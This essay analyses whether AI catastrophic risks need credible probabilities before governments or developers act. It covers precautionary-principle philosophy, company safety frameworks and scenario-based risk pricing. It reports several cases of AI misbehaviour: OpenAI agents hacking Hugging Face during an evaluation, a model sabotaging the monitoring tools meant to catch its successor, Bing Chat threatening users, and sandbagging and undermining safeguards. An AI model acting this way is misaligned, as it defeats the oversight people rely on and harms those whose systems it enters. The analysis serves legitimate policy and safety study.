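Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an excellent record on other kinds of questions is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimate. Someone who is good at predicting elections, for example, has shown no skill at predicting alien landings. They also argue, using a thought experiment, that the usual scoring systems cannot catch a person who exaggerates rare dangers.

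Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G also knows the true probabilities but never reports one below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, G is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and each error worsens G's score very little on average. If G's lowest probability is ε, the number of forecasts needed to show reliably that F is better grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and as 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts. With ε at 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

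These figures assume that F and G forecast different events, which adds a lot of random variation to the comparison. If they forecast the same events, the number of forecasts needed falls to roughly 10/ε², or about a hundred thousand under either score. No one makes that many forecasts, so the point still holds, though by a smaller margin.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high. People who think AI will transform the world are also more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

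These probabilities matter because policymakers could act on them. If an AI catastrophe could kill billions of people, even a 1 percent probability of it implies an expected loss that could justify halting AI development. The case for halting it would then rest almost entirely on an estimate that nobody can defend.

### What they want governments to do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies, and they confine their objection to public policy. They argue against, for example, a law that bans open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because such models might one day contribute to extinction. Their objection doesn't extend to a developer that tests whether its model can help with pathogens, or that adds safeguards because it cannot rule such help out.

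*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, favours policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Examples are early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and defences against particular attacks. The paper opposes "nonproliferation" measures, such as licences to build powerful models. It argues that too many organisations already know how to build such models, and that a society relying on a single barrier is badly exposed when that barrier fails.

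They therefore treat the pathogen scenario and the sabotage scenario differently. They accept that the risk of bioweapons is real but want defences at the points where an attacker buys materials or orders synthetic DNA, since these also stop attackers who do not use AI. They apply the term "speculative" to catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its developer's intent. By this they mean that research might yet show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. By the same reasoning, a government worried about sabotage should fund research before it restricts development.

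They have since clarified that they do not rule out precaution. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they ask for a stronger justification when a measure restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They require more evidence for measures that restrict liberty more.

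In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They called it "plausible" that more capable agents would upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. They gave no probability and were not certain, but they thought the evidence strong enough that "urgent action is warranted". By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wanted managing AI risks to centre on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. So even the best-known critics of these probabilities will act on a plausible threat, provided the action does not restrict people much.

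Some of their policies are harder to defend as safe regardless of which assumptions about AI are correct. They recommend cautiously promoting competition and open releases for now, though they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That advice makes sense only if such an AI is fairly unlikely to appear soon, which is a judgment of probability. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, disputes several of their assumptions, including that control can keep AI safe without alignment.

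### Ranking threats against each other and against present harms

A government also needs to know which threats to deal with first, and a plausibility test only identifies the ones that qualify. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments have to prioritise and do not worry much about alien invasions. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responds to a public statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and asks whether extinction from AI is as pressing as a pandemic already under way or a war that has made nuclear weapons an imminent threat.

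Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, defines risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. People who warn of extinction count every future human life as exposed, which makes the second term enormous, but they often describe the hazard only as "AI". Benthall wants them to be more precise and considers mundane losses far more likely than extinction.

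Ranking threats by expected loss requires a probability for each, with a range narrow enough to settle the order. Suppose one threat has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, for an expected loss of ten lives a year. Another would kill 10 million, with a yearly probability somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Its expected loss is between one and 100 lives a year, so it could rank above or below the first.

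Some critics argue that hypothetical catastrophes draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that people offered a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and AI in warfare while technology executives get rich. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay by AI researchers, warns that attention to a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from mass surveillance and disinformation.

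In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that by invoking speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race, these groups have replaced established safety methods with vague ones, which speeds up the military use of AI and lowers the standard of safety. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI models to meet the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical systems.

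A probability standard favors documented harms because people can count them. But not every present concern would meet it, since nobody has a credible probability for the erosion of social trust or for democratic backsliding. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both more important than the catastrophic risks if AI develops as they expect. A strict demand for numbers could exclude these concerns along with extinction.

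### Vivid stories

A plausibility test may also favour whoever tells the best story. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the ethicist Nancy Jecker suggests that media outlets are tempted to emphasise distant disasters to get clicks, and that technology leaders with money at stake know such fears can eclipse present harms. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal cites research showing that people overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily recall. A film about killer AI may therefore make an AI attack seem more likely, as shark films do for shark attacks.

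Requiring a probability makes the person telling a story estimate how likely each step is. If a path has six steps and each has an even chance of succeeding, the whole path has a less than 2 percent chance, however convincing it sounds. This method can also give bad estimates. As titotal recounts, the forecaster Nate Silver used it in 2015 to give Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, probably because he treated the stages as independent when a candidate who survived one was more likely to survive the next. Vivid stories also distort the estimates, since the bias that titotal describes affects the people who make them.

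### Holding companies and regulators to account

A number would give critics something to dispute, which verbal ratings such as Anthropic's do not. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), invites the leading developers, if they believe that the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low, "to quantify those beliefs where others can see and critique them". MIRI itself thinks that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding.

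Experience alone would rarely prove such a number wrong. If a company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the real figure is 1 in 100, a decade without a catastrophe is still about 90 percent likely. Critics would have to examine the company's assumptions and data, so publishing only the final figure would not make a company much more accountable. Requiring a number also gives companies an incentive to cheat. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below thresholds, and recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

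### No number exists, or no one has produced it

Critics who ask for probabilities disagree about whether experts can supply them. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that no credible number for AI extinction exists, and conclude that governments should not impose costly restrictions on the basis of that risk. Others, including the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, a co-author of *Dark Speculation*, believe that experts can produce useful numbers and want governments to require them. Carpenter's *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

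For the sabotage scenario, Carpenter's approach would mean commissioning an estimate now, despite the lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt the estimate and look for measures that are worth taking without one. Someone who combined the two positions, requiring a credible estimate while denying that one is possible, would permanently exclude a threat no matter how large it was.

A required estimate would also have to state what it assumes people will do about the danger. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that analysts can calculate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody tried to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because developers make their systems more controllable as part of building a good product. The standard could instead require two probabilities, one with a proposed policy and one without it. The difference between them is also what policymakers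 most need to know.

### Replies

Defenders of forecasting answer that everyone who discusses AI policy already makes forecasts, only vaguer ones. "Negligible" is an estimate, and people interpret such words very differently. Numerical forecasts also show how people reason. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10 percent, and then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first might jump to one in a thousand while the second moves only to 10.2 percent, which shows that the second already expected such an attack. On this view, forecasts are most useful for identifying warning signs and tracking how opinion changes, and a policymaker can use them without trusting any single estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

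This is a better answer to the charge that the numbers are useless than to the charge that they are unjustified. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of measurable milestones, such as AI's economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. A government can use a warning sign to decide when to look harder at a threat, but the sign does not provide the justification Narayanan and Kapoor demand for restricting people's freedom.

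The other main reply is that an unreliable estimate supports confidence in safety no more than it supports alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Another reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the danger is negligible, but asked whether they should not also help if it is high. MIRI similarly complains that developers' frameworks express a confidence in safety that the developers have not earned.

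Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in a footnote. They place the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and would examine low estimates just as critically if someone used those to justify restrictions. This political principle explains why a government might leave companies alone when it has no credible number, but it isn't evidence that the companies' products are safe. People who think that releasing a dangerous model also imposes on others without their consent will put the burden on the developer instead.

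## The case for defending against plausible threats without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Political philosophers have long allowed an exception under the harm principle, which lets a government restrict one person's liberty to prevent harm to others. The principle normally applies only when the harm is probable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, some philosophers would extend it to severe, scientifically plausible harms of unknown probability. On this view, a developer whose model could plausibly help someone start a pandemic owes the public some protection now.

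This is one version of the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental policy often summed up as "better safe than sorry". Regulators had disregarded asbestos and other dangers because nobody had proved that they caused harm, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further in the Wingspread statement. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and wanted the activity's proponents to carry the burden of proof.

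Read literally, the Wingspread statement covers nearly everything people do. Defenders of precaution have therefore looked for conditions under which it is reasonable.

### Gardiner's conditions and Sunstein's principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a "core" precautionary principle with a narrow scope. In an article on climate ethics, Gardiner (2004) took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and he added a requirement of realism in a fuller version two years later. People should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin, when:

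- they have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to doubt the ones they have;
- the other options could end in an outcome that nobody could accept;
- they care little about what they might gain by taking the chance;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Gardiner gives the everyday example of a homeowner who pays a modest insurance premium so that a fire cannot ruin her. Gardiner also observes that many critics of the precautionary principle are really disputing whether its conditions hold in a particular case.

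*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, uses practices from navigation to argue that no single decision rule captures precaution. This may well be true, but it mostly weakens Gardiner's claim to have found the "core" of precaution. The conditions could still be good reasons for caution wherever all of them hold.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a similar principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing for precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when a precaution costs money now and its benefits come much later, and some dangers are uncertain in the sense that they can't be assigned probabilities. Only the third reason directly supports acting without a probability. Someone who demands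 credible probabilities could still agree that people misjudge expected losses.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option", meaning the ability to prevent the harm later. AI developers face this choice when they release a model. They can't recall copies that people have downloaded, but if they offer the model only through their own servers, they can add safeguards or withdraw access when a danger becomes clearer. Waiting to allow downloads has drawbacks, but developers can still allow them later.

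### Do AI threats meet the conditions?

The condition about probabilities is the easiest to satisfy. If estimates of extinction from AI are as poorly founded as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, decision-makers have good reason to doubt them. The sabotage scenario also meets this condition. The pathogen scenario is less clear because forecasters can estimate parts of it within a range. If they produced a narrow range for the whole scenario, Gardiner's principle would no longer apply, and a developer could use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

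A pandemic that kills millions is an unacceptable outcome. Sabotage of a monitoring tool hurts nobody by itself, so it counts as one only because of what a later model does with the weakness. That step is the least understood part of the path to harm, and Meta assumes it without explaining it.

Whether a threat is realistic is harder to settle. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that all scholars of precaution seem to agree that a threat must be realistic, because they want to exclude far-fetched fantasies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as precedent, analogy or coherence with existing knowledge. But he distinguishes plausibility even from minimal probability, since someone can accept a threat as plausible and still think it almost impossible.

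Critics can object to either reading of "realistic". If it means only that the steps fit existing knowledge, the principle may require defences against things that will almost certainly never occur. If it means "not too unlikely", the principle still relies on a judgment of probability. The second reading is more sensible, and accepting it concedes fairly little, because a developer can judge that a threat is too likely to dismiss without being able to say whether its probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

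The most difficult condition is having little to lose. For climate change, Gardiner could cite an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 percent of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that with a permanent loss of 2 percent, Americans would double their incomes by 2062 instead of 2060.

AI has no comparable figure, because the losses from possible precautions vary so much. Having a person review a model's changes to monitoring tools takes some staff time. Filtering dangerous biology questions also blocks some legitimate biologists. Halting development of more capable models would give up whatever medicines and discoveries those models would have produced, which few people would call a small loss. Gardiner's principle therefore supports the review and probably a well-designed filter, but it supports a halt only for someone who thinks no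 benefit could outweigh the risk of catastrophe.

### No accident record

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to reject it, partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a standard of evidence can be so high that policymakers systematically neglect certain risks, most clearly new ones.

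Suppose a new model is the first that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. On the day before its release, nobody has used it in an attack, but that would also be true if it were useless to attackers. The lack of attacks therefore isn't evidence that the model is either dangerous or safe.

After an AI model is released, a period without incidents begins to provide evidence of safety, but that evidence builds slowly. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of those successes. But a shuttle with a 1 in 10 chance of exploding on every flight would have about a 39 percent chance of completing nine in a row. AI developers are in a worse position than the shuttle's engineers because they keep replacing their models, and years of safe use of one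 model provide little information about a successor that can do things the first could not.

OpenAI accepts a version of this argument, since it recognises in its framework that harms that have never occurred may need safeguards. It also considers new kinds of cyberattack generally the most serious, because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Scarce attacks leave few past cases from which to estimate a probability, so a strict probability standard would tend to exclude the attacks OpenAI considers most serious.

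There is now some evidence from real incidents. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called for urgent action without first giving a probability. But a small incident is useful evidence about a catastrophe only if both would come about in the same way. The hack made it more plausible that an AI agent will break into other people's systems, but it has almost no bearing on whether novices can grow a pathogen.

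For some threats, developers may not get decisive evidence until the harm occurs. If a model weakens the tools that monitor it, its developer is less able to find out, so the developer's records could look normal until a later model exploits the flaw. This argument is weaker for the pathogen scenario, because developers can measure, before any attack, how much a model helps novices with laboratory work.

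People also have to suspect a danger before they will look for it. Casper and colleagues quote the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone hole. Scientists predicted damage before detecting any, and the predictions motivated people to check. Ignoring the danger until someone had measured it would have removed a reason to measure it.

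### Who controls the evidence

AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, and they have reasons not to share it. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem, but Casper and colleagues complain that it never published a report explaining which technical and organisational choices had caused the behaviour. Companies may even avoid creating the evidence. Legal guides warn engineers that an email about a dangerous design could later help the other side in court. A regulator that waits for proof would then reward the companies that keep the fewest records.

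Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those that delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They object to a 2024 article by seventeen researchers that asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt hard-to-reverse AI policies. They report that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose.

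The tobacco comparison is a good reason to distrust an industry that keeps asking for more proof, but it doesn't show that governments should act where evidence is missing. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed. Companies may also use their control of information to exaggerate a danger, as some critics think AI companies do when they talk about extinction.

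Casper and colleagues propose a remedy that works against distortion in either direction. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. They argue that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In February 2025, they judged that the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

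So even these critics of "evidence-based" policy don't claim that a plausible threat is enough to justify banning a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so the two sides disagree mainly about burdensome restrictions. But reporting rules don't stop an attack, and a developer that can't rule out that its model helps with pathogens still has to decide whether to restrict it.

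### Possible catastrophes on the other side

If one side argues from a possible catastrophe, its opponents can be expected to do the same. A filter meant to stop terrorists may block the biologist who would have developed a vaccine in time to stop a natural pandemic. If a careful developer pauses, a careless one may take the lead and lose control of its model. If governments restrict powerful models to a few organizations or people, one of them may use the models to seize power. The causal path in each of these stories is about as easy to identify as those in the pathogen and sabotage scenarios.

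The main objection to acting on plausibility alone is that it can justify both taking a precaution and avoiding it, since either choice may have a plausible causal path to catastrophe. Without probabilities, a developer can't compare the expected losses of the two choices, so it has no way to decide between them. Maximin, the rule of picking the option with the least bad worst case, doesn't help either, because the worst case of every option is a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies to benefits, since enthusiasts can argue that AI might cure most diseases and that slowing it down might therefore lead to millions of deaths.

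In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) made this objection to the most demanding form of precaution, which he called "literally paralyzing" because it forbids both regulation and inaction. His later principle avoids part of the problem by covering only catastrophes. Defenders such as the economist Alan Randall reply that Sunstein assumed that every risk triggers the principle and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. In the historical record of late regulation, those dangers were usually unequal.

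That reply is convincing for asbestos, where builders could use other materials, but weaker when a precaution is itself dangerous. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) argues that principles like Gardiner's fail even for climate change, which seems to suit them best. Rawls imagined one decision-maker with two well-defined options, but real governments do not know in detail how to run a world without fossil fuels, and trying may carry catastrophic risks of its own. An ambitious policy can also undermine its own aim if polluting industries move abroad or angry voters elect a government that abandons it. AI developers have a similar problem when they consider stopping alone, which is one reason Anthropic gives for not committing to its own recommendations unilaterally.

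### Hansson's tests

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a way to sort these competing possibilities. His subject was nanotechnology. Critics feared self-replicating machines, enthusiasts promised an end to major diseases, and both relied on what he calls mere possibility arguments. The negative form is that doing A can lead to B, B must not happen, and therefore nobody should do A.

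Some of these arguments are good. If a visitor to an arms factory points a new pistol at his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, someone should tell him that it might be loaded, even if there is no reason to think it is. But people can invent an unlimited number of such arguments. For example, almost any action might set off social conflicts that end in a war, and so might not taking it. Hansson would disregard that possibility because it isn't specific to the choice at hand.

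Hansson proposes two tests for an argument against doing A because it could lead to B. The argument fails the test of alternative effects if A could also lead to an opposite result that is at least as plausible as B and at least as important to bring about as B is to prevent. It fails the test of alternative causes if B, or something equally bad, is at least as plausible without A. For example, some people opposed nanotechnology because it might widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Hansson answers that any useful new technology might do this, so it is no reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

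A developer about to release a model with no filter on dangerous biology might add one to prevent an attack. But a filter that blocks everyone might also prevent biologists from developing a vaccine. If that outcome is at least as plausible as an attack, it defeats the argument for such a filter. The developer can respond by letting vetted biologists use the unfiltered model. This preserves most of the possible benefit, so opponents can object only to the harm done by delays and mistaken refusals.

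The test of alternative causes is whether the novice could do as well without the model. OpenAI and Meta already apply a similar test, since their "net new" criterion excludes outcomes that people could bring about without frontier AI. The result depends partly on who applies the test. If three developers offer equally capable models with no filter, a fourth developer's filter achieves little, but a regulator that can require filters from all four could achieve much more.

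To prevent sabotage, a developer could ban models from all safety research. A ban probably fails the test of alternative effects, because models might also build the tools that catch a dangerous successor, and nobody can show that this is less plausible than sabotage. Having people review the models' changes would give up much less of that potential benefit. The test of alternative causes doesn't defeat the case for review either, because although a careless engineer can also break a monitoring tool, a hidden weakness that a later model can exploit is far more specific to letting models do safety research.

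Hansson's tests therefore answer the careless version of the objection, in which any story cancels any other. They also push people towards precautions that keep most of the benefit. But they don't answer the objection completely, because two specific and serious possibilities can pass the tests and support opposite choices. To keep probabilities out, Hansson treats two possibilities as equal when nobody can tell which is more plausible, so an opposing possibility of this kind is enough to defeat the case for a precaution. He points out that this may only cancel the argument against an action, without showing that anyone should take it. He leaves undecided his own example of insect-sized flying robots, which might carry out attacks or might gather intelligence that prevents wars.

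For the possibilities that remain, Hansson suggests asking whether the danger is novel, whether it is limited in space or time, and whether it disturbs a complex system in balance. These questions favour defending against a pathogen, which can spread worldwide and cannot be recalled. An overly strict filter can also cause deaths, but the developer can loosen it as soon as the harm becomes clear. The questions are less useful for assessing a precaution such as a long international halt to AI development. Supporters and opponents of a halt can both describe a novel catastrophe with no obvious limits, so a government would have to judge, at least roughly, which catastrophe was more likely.

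## The case for admitting plausible threats and ranking them by probability

If a government has to judge roughly which of two catastrophes is more likely, it could make the same judgment about every threat it considers. On an intermediate view based on this idea, a developer or regulator uses plausibility to choose which threats to study, and estimates of probability, however rough, to decide how much to spend on each.

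This view keeps a threat on the list even when nobody has estimated its probability, which a strict probability standard would not do. It also goes beyond a plausibility standard by giving developers a reason to spend more on one plausible threat than on another. A developer might start by assigning a few researchers to the pathogen scenario and a few to the sabotage scenario. If tests then showed that models were helping novices complete the hardest laboratory steps, the developer would raise its estimate for the pathogen scenario and spend more on filters. The sabotage researchers would keep working even if nobody could estimate the probability of their scenario.

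### Matching the precaution to the threat

The philosopher Daniel Steel provides a basis for this view in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He treats the precautionary principle as a rule with three adjustable parts: how bad a harm must be to call for a precaution, how much people must know about the harm, and what precaution they should take. His proportionality principle governs how to set these parts. Roughly, a precaution should be more aggressive when the threat is more plausible and more severe.

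Steel breaks proportionality into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. A rule to restrict anything that could plausibly lead to catastrophe cannot consistently justify halting AI development, because a halt could also plausibly lead to catastrophe. Someone who wants to keep the rule needs a milder precaution, such as human review of a model's changes to monitoring tools. *Efficiency* means preferring the consistent precautions that have less harmful side effects. If two biology filters stop attackers equally well, a developer should choose the one that lets vetted researchers through.

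Neither requirement calls for a numerical probability. Steel's principle therefore supports a graded response, but it doesn't fully support ranking by probability, because "more plausible" can mean either that the evidence for each step is better or that the harm is more likely. A developer who spent only in proportion to the evidence would favour familiar threats over new ones, so the intermediate view also needs some judgment of likelihood.

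### Three tiered policies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already respond to some threats in stages. OpenAI separates the dangers it tracks, which meet its five criteria, from those in its Research Categories. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological threats into the Research Categories, partly because fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain, which makes an attack less likely. It also noted that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, a reason unrelated to how likely an attack is.

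OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each Research Category. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. The response to it is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model has also reached a High or Critical threshold in a tracked area. For autonomous replication, the response is to make the category a tracked one. The responses to sandbagging and undermining safeguards are more immediate.

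In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, to help it notice less extreme risks sooner (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025, updated April 2026). A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of "significant but not severe harm". It reaches the other level, for stealth and situational awareness, if Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further precautions.

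At both levels, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model. For stealth, it must also do so before high-risk use inside the company, and it may accept the risk if it considers the model very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations. Only the higher tier, the Critical Capability Levels, requires a safety case.

The two tiers for weapons differ in the size of the harm, not its probability. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the change in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed the earlier tier but objected that Google had not explained how to distinguish significant from severe harm, and called the stealth definition "notably vague". Probability matters more when Google decides how strong the safeguards should be. Google wants them proportionate to the "expected impact" of a model's risk, and takes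 past attempts at misuse into account.

Anthropic varies the argument it asks for. In its recommendations for the whole industry, a developer whose AI systems could plausibly commit sabotage should argue strongly that they will not make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. While the risk is "merely plausible", this argument can be fairly simple and rest mostly on what the systems are unable to do. As the risk becomes "harder to rule out", the developer will probably need some combination of other evidence:

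- restrictions and code review that limit the opportunities for sabotage;
- tests showing that the systems cannot commit sabotage without anyone noticing;
- monitoring of what the systems do inside the company;
- evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage users.

The burden rises again once AI can automate a leading company's research. The systems might then produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so Anthropic wants analysts to consider whether the systems have manipulated it. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for sabotage continuously but does not guarantee it.

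A risk can become harder to rule out without becoming more likely. Suppose a new model is capable of hiding a flaw in a monitoring tool but has no tendency to do so. Sabotage may be no more probable than with the previous model, but the developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable of it. Under Anthropic's rule, the developer must replace that argument with another. This is sensible even if nobody can estimate the probability of sabotage.

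These policies show that companies can sort threats into tiers without a credible probability for each. They are weaker evidence that companies can rank threats by probability, since the tiers depend mostly on whether a threat is testable, how severe it is, or how hard it is to rule out.

### Writing scenarios and pricing them

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to produce the missing estimates. It extends the US terrorism-insurance exercise to AI. The procedure has six steps:

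1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a government body, writes one detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. It sends the story to a group of underwriters, who estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and observed events into an overall estimate of the risk.
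5. It publishes the story and the revised figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

Each story has to specify who acts, what they do, in what order and under what circumstances. The actors may be people, machines or nature. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars. 5,000 people ride in those cars before the city shuts the system down.

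The most useful stories also include a point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, one such point is the terrorist's request to the model. A government or developer could monitor for such requests, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the materials and consider warning passengers. If the underwriters price the story with and without this response, the difference shows how much the response is worth. For a government with a limited budget, that figure is more useful than an estimate of the total risk.

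Carpenter and colleagues also work out what people miss by not doing the exercise. Let λ be the underwriters' estimate of how many times a year an event will happen, and ξ their estimate of the average loss when it does. The expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. Let π be the probability that an analyst who does not take part would have thought of the threat anyway. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by:

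(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters expect an attack once in a thousand years, with a loss of $50 billion, so the expected loss is $50 million a year. If π is 0.2, the other analyst counts only $10 million of this on average and misses $40 million. The missing amounts add up across threats. The analyst also underestimates how widely losses could vary from year to year.

Under the paper's assumptions, the exercise helps most in its early rounds, and it helps less if outsiders get better at noticing threats on their own. The agency should continue as long as the expected benefits of another round, such as better estimates and new precautions, outweigh the effort of writing and assessing another story.

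The formula measures the other analyst's error against the underwriters' own figures, so it assumes that those figures are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about the size of a loss, but they assume that these mistakes average out to zero. In the example above, ignoring the attack would understate the yearly loss by $50 million. If the underwriters thought the attack was ten times as frequent as it really is, they would overstate the loss by $450 million, so the exercise would produce a larger error than ignoring the attack.

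The paper's main protection against such exaggeration is to keep the storytellers and the underwriters separate. Underwriters can be sceptical of stories they did not invent, and good ones will lower their estimate of a story's frequency as its damage becomes more extreme. But if both groups are anxious, a single exaggerated story could raise the estimated risk enough for a regulator to ban or delay AI. This is more likely early on, when few other stories balance it.

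Detail also makes it harder to estimate frequency. Underwriters can price the subway attack because they know how many cars and passengers it involves, but an attack matching every detail will almost certainly never happen. They therefore have to estimate how often attacks *like* it will happen, and two underwriters may disagree about which attacks count. If the agency later writes a story about poison in an airport, it must also avoid counting the same group of attackers twice.

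Carpenter and colleagues have developed the procedure mathematically but have not reported a trial. They suggest that the best way to find out whether it is useless is to run it. They acknowledge that a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions that nobody had imagined. They also say that publishing the stories could teach attackers, so they think some should stay private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

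### Threats that wait

A company can put a threat in a research tier, promise to study it, and leave people unprotected in the meantime. OpenAI reviews its Research Categories "periodically" but sets no date by which it must promote or drop one. For autonomous replication, it lists a change of category as the response, so any new safeguards would come only after that change.

Events in 2026 partly support this objection. The Research Categories had included undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy since April 2025. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI then required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involved tools, for models above a capability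 threshold. The new monitors look for attempts to defeat safeguards, among other things.

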